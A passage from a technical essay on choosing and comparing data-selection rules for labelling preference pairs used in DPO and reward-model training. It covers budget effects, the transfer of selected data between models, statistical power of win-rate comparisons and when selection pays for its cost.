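The third step is only partly true. A developer can measure how varied the pool is without any labels, and can estimate label noise by asking two annotators to label the same 100 pairs. If they agree on 63, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, which is good enough for planning. It is much harder to estimate how much more the final model would gain from one set of pairs than from another, because the pairs interact during training.

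The choice also depends on how the developer will use the pairs. Selecting pairs with small implicit margins worked better for DPO than for reward models. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin suggest that a margin computed from DPO is a better measure of difficulty for DPO than for a reward model.

The fourth step assumes that the rules differ enough to be worth comparing, but sometimes they don't. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares four strategies for choosing which question to ask a new user about their preferences. Across four datasets, three of the strategies came first at least once on validation data. But the strategies differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, so any of them would have been good enough.

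Lowell, Lipton and Wallace make the argument most openly in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), which concerns text classification. They tested entropy, committee disagreement and BALD on four datasets with three types of model. In 75% of the combinations of dataset, model and training-set size, at least one rule beat random selection. But a developer has to choose one rule in advance, and individually, the rules beat random selection only 60.9% of the time. Lowell and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear anyone can predict when a rule will work. The choice of pretrained word vectors also changed the results noticeably.

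### Does the size of the budget predict the winner?

The strongest opposing view is that the budget alone is a good guide: choose representative examples when labels are few and uncertain ones when they are many. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, support it with a simple model. Suppose a share $p$ of examples is easy to learn and the rest are hard. With $m_1$ labels on easy examples and $m_2$ on hard ones, the total error is

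$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

where $E$ is a falling learning curve and $\alpha$ is the relative speed of learning on the hard examples. The next label should go wherever it lowers this total more.

*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) gives an example in which half the examples are easy, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $E(m)$ is $e^{-0.1m}$. With five labels in each group, another easy label lowers the error about twelve times as much as a hard one. With 100 in each, another easy label barely lowers the error, and a hard one lowers it several hundred times as much. If labels are split evenly between the groups, hard labels become more useful than easy ones at a total of about 63.

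A second reason to avoid uncertain examples at first is that a model trained on very few labels estimates its uncertainty badly. In image classification with 1 to 10 labels per class in each round, Hacohen and colleagues found that the usual rules did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Their rule groups the images into clusters and picks the most typical image to label from each of the largest clusters that have no label yet. A model trained on ten CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, plus unlabelled images, reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points higher than with random selection.

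The theory is harder to apply to preference pairs. It assumes that the error falls to zero with enough labels, so "hard" means slow to learn. But a group of preference pairs may be hard because readers disagree, as with the two poems about rain, and a large budget is no reason to buy more labels for such a group. The theorem that guarantees a switch also requires the error to fall faster than any power of the number of labels. If the error followed a pure power law, the same calculation would favour hard examples at every budget.

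Even where a switch exists, the developer has to know which side of it the budget is on. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, write that this is difficult in practice because it depends on the dataset and the model. They avoid the question with a score that changes gradually from coverage to uncertainty:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i \in D} U_i\,\max_{j \in S}\,k(z_i, z_j)$$

This is facility location with each example weighted by the model's uncertainty about it, $U_i$. In the earlier pool of six Python pairs, three cooking pairs and one garbled pair, unweighted facility location picks a Python pair first, with a score of 6.1 against 4.0 for a cooking pair. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for the Python pairs and 0.8 for the others, the scores become 1.03 and 2.36, so the weighted version picks a cooking pair first.

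When labels are few, the method rescales the model's predictions to match its accuracy on held-out labels. This makes a poor model almost equally uncertain about every example, so the weights have little effect. As labels accumulate, the method narrows the distance over which one example can represent another, until each represents only itself and the ranking depends on uncertainty alone. The method matched or beat the best existing methods in almost every test on five image benchmarks.

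Nobody seems to have tested this switch directly on preference data, and Oh and colleagues list such schedules among the methods they did not try. The indirect evidence is mixed. Zhao and Jun's results on HH-RLHF fit the budget view, since D-optimal design did well early and selecting near-ties became more competitive later. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the rules that selected pairs with clear quality gaps reached their best scores with few pairs, while random selection under IPO and SimPO did well only with large datasets.

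The size of the budget doesn't explain every result. Entropy was already useful to Xu and colleagues with 300 labels per round, perhaps because pretraining makes a language model's uncertainty informative from the start. But pretraining can't explain the InfoMax results, where the use of the data predicted performance better than the budget did. With the same 60,000 pairs, InfoMax did worse than random selection in DPO and better in reward-model training.

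### Learning which rule to use along the way

A developer could also start labelling and use the results to choose the next rule. Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, removes different kinds of examples from the labelled set, retrains the model and checks which removal harms it most. It then selects more examples of that kind to label. In their theory, when each batch is small, the best policy uses one rule at a time and switches once, so the developer doesn't need to find an ideal mixture of rules.

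SelectAL retrains the model many times and needs held-out labels, which are scarce at the start. When Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland tried to reproduce it without the original code, its estimates of the budget regime were inconsistent and it performed much worse than reported. Both papers tested only images. With preference data the signal would probably be even weaker, because a few hundred extra pairs may change a win rate by less than the test can detect. An adaptive method like this replaces one large experiment with a series of small, noisy ones.

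### The labels a comparison uses up

Lowell and colleagues raise a more basic objection. To find out whether a rule beats random selection, a developer needs a fairly large random sample of labels, and the rule was meant to avoid that expense. A small early test may not help, because a rule that beats random selection at first can do worse than it later.

A developer can replay the selection on a dataset that already has labels. The developer hides the labels, lets each rule choose its pairs, then reveals the labels for those pairs and trains on them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses this approach to compare random selection, entropy, disagreement between models, BAL-PM and Muldrew and colleagues' certainty rule. Each rule has to choose its whole batch from fixed predictions before seeing any labels. A replay needs no new labels, but it can't show how annotators would label responses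 that nobody has written yet. The old dataset also has to resemble the new one, because the best rule can change between datasets, as it did in Lowell and colleagues' replays.

A pilot that compares two selection rules doesn't waste its labels. If a developer buys 1,000 labels with each rule, all 2,000 can go into the final training set. The developer loses only to the extent that the worse rule's labels are less useful. The rule that does better in the pilot may not be the better one at a larger budget, so it is safer to repeat the comparison partway through data collection.

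Drawing a share of every batch at random makes such repeats possible. Suppose a selected label is worth 1.5 random ones and the budget is 10,000 labels. If 20% are drawn at random, the batch is worth 14,000 random labels, compared with 15,000 if all are selected. In return, the developer gets an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy across the pool and 2,000 random pairs to compare with 2,000 selected ones. The random share also gives some protection if the selection rule turns out to be harmful.

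### Reusing selected data for a later model

Labeled data often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. When Lowell and colleagues trained one type of text classifier on data selected by another, the results beat random selection only 37.5% of the time. For recognizing names in text, however, the transferred data usually still beat random data.

Those classifiers had very different designs. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with three pretrained language models that are more alike: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They simulated buying 1,500 labels in steps of 50 on four text classification tasks, and measured the area under the learning curve. The table counts the 72 combinations in which one model selected the data and another trained on it:

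| Selection rule | Better than random | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Core-set (diversity) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| BADGE (uncertainty and diversity) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 40 | 15 | 17 |

When Jelenić and colleagues ignored the part of each curve before 500 labels, 56 transfers were better than random selection and only 5 were worse. Entropy then did almost as well as BADGE. They suggest that entropy explores the boundary between classes one patch at a time, starting with different patches for different models, while BADGE samples along the whole boundary from the start.

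These results make reuse look less risky than Lowell and colleagues feared, at least for similar models and a few hundred labels or more. Reuse could be riskier for preference data, because the old model may have written the responses as well as selected the pairs. A successor that no longer makes the old model's mistakes would learn little from pairs that correct them. Zhang and colleagues also found that their rule picked different pairs for different model families. A developer who expects to replace the model soon can add a second model to the comparison and train it on the pairs the first one selected.

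### Running the comparison

A sound comparison changes the selection rule and keeps everything else the same:

1. Decide what the data are for and choose one main measure before seeing any results. The same pairs can rank first for DPO and last for reward models.
2. Fix one pool, one starting model and one training recipe. In online collection the responses will differ once training begins, so fix the prompts and the number of responses per prompt instead.
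3. Give every rule the same number of pairs, and include random selection. If the pairs already have labels, train on the full dataset too.
4. Tune every rule on prompts that play no part in the final test. Random selection should get as many trials of settings such as the learning rate and $\beta$ as the other rules get.
5. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, for example 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pairs, and plot the learning curves.
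6. Run each rule with several random seeds. Draw a new random subset each time, and a new initial labelled set if the rule needs one.
7. Score the models with at least two judges, including one that didn't label the training pairs. Check answer length and accuracy on general benchmarks as well, since a model can win over a judge while losing other abilities.
8. Record the computing time spent on generating candidates, scoring them and tuning the rule.

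Step 4 matters because trying many settings makes a rule look better by luck. Suppose twelve settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the twelve scores will be 2.4 points too high on average, which is enough to make a rule appear to beat another that is equally good. Arabelly and colleagues note that diversity-based methods often need careful tuning, so their scores can be inflated in the same way.

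The learning curves in step 5 show how many labels a selection rule saves, which a comparison at a single budget can't. If the selected pairs reach a given score with 3,000 labels and random pairs need 4,000, the rule saves 25% of the labels at that score. The curves also show whether the rule's lead is growing or shrinking as labels are added.

Repeating training with different random seeds takes the most computation, and preference studies tend to use few seeds. Jelenić and colleagues ran every combination 20 times and Lowell and colleagues ran theirs ten times, but both used much smaller models. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training runs, the average scores of two selection rules with three runs each must differ by about 3.4 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. With five runs each, the required difference falls to 2.2 points, and with ten it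 falls to 1.4.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* decides in advance to count gaps of at least 0.8 points on the fine-tuning benchmarks and 2 points on the reward benchmark as significant. This is good practice, but the thresholds look too low, because the average gains in the five-seed repeat runs were smaller than the original gains by more than these amounts.

### How large a difference the test can detect

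Even a comparison between two finished models is uncertain, because the test uses a limited number of prompts. A win rate $w$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this is 1.76 points for a win rate near 50%. If two such models are judged independently, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.76 = 2.5$ points, so the win rates must differ by about 4.9 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level.

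Paired judging lowers this figure. Both models answer the same prompts against the same opponent, and the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both models win or both lose add nothing to the difference. If the results differ on a share $q$ of the prompts, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. Independent results near 50% would differ on half the prompts. If the two models' results differ on only 30%, a gap of 3.8 points is enough:

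| Test prompts | Standard error of one win rate | Gap needed, judged independently | Gap needed, paired, results differ on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| 805 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' 11-point lead over a random subset with Llama-3.1-8B is well above the noise from test prompts. The gains of about 1 point for small-margin pairs don't clearly exceed that noise on any single dataset.

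These gaps are the smallest that would count as significant, and a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time. A developer needs about 9,800 prompts with independent judging, or 5,900 with pairing at 30%, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. More prompts don't reduce variation between training runs, so a developer who also has that problem has to add seeds.

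Testing many rules also makes false winners more likely. If eight rules are all exactly as good as random selection, and each is tested separately at the 95% level with independent tests, the chance that at least one will appear to differ is about one in three. The simplest protection is to repeat the winning comparison with new seeds and prompts.

### When selection pays for itself

Suppose random selection needs $n_R$ labels to reach a target score and a rule needs $n_S$. If each label costs $c$, selection pays when

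$$c\,(n_R - n_S) > C_{\text{select}} + C_{\text{test}}$$

where $C_{\text{select}}$ is the cost of running the rule and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of the comparison.

The following prices are illustrative. A GPU-hour costs \$3. Random selection needs 10,000 labels and the rule needs 7,500. Generating and scoring candidates takes 100 more GPU-hours than random selection, or \$300. The comparison replays two rules at four budgets with five seeds each, which makes 40 training runs of 8 GPU-hours, or \$960. The total of \$1,260 buys a saving of 2,500 labels, so selection breaks even at about 50 cents per label:

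| Source of labels | Price per label | Value of 2,500 labels | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | \$0.01 | \$25 | −\$1,235 |
| Crowdworker | \$1 | \$2,500 | +\$1,240 |
| Specialist | \$20 | \$50,000 | +\$48,740 |

The break-even price per label is higher if the rule might not work. Suppose there is an even chance that the comparison finds no saving and the developer returns to random selection. The expected saving is then 1,250 labels. The comparison still costs \$960, and the expected cost of running the rule is \$150, so the break-even price rises to about 89 cents. If no suitable labelled dataset exists and the developer has to buy 2,000 labels with no further use, even a rule that is certain to work saves only 500 labels net, and the break-even price is about \$2.50.

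When a model judge labels the data, saving labels is rarely worth the trouble, so selection is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. When specialists label the data, the comparison costs so little relative to the labels that a developer could afford to run it with many more seeds.
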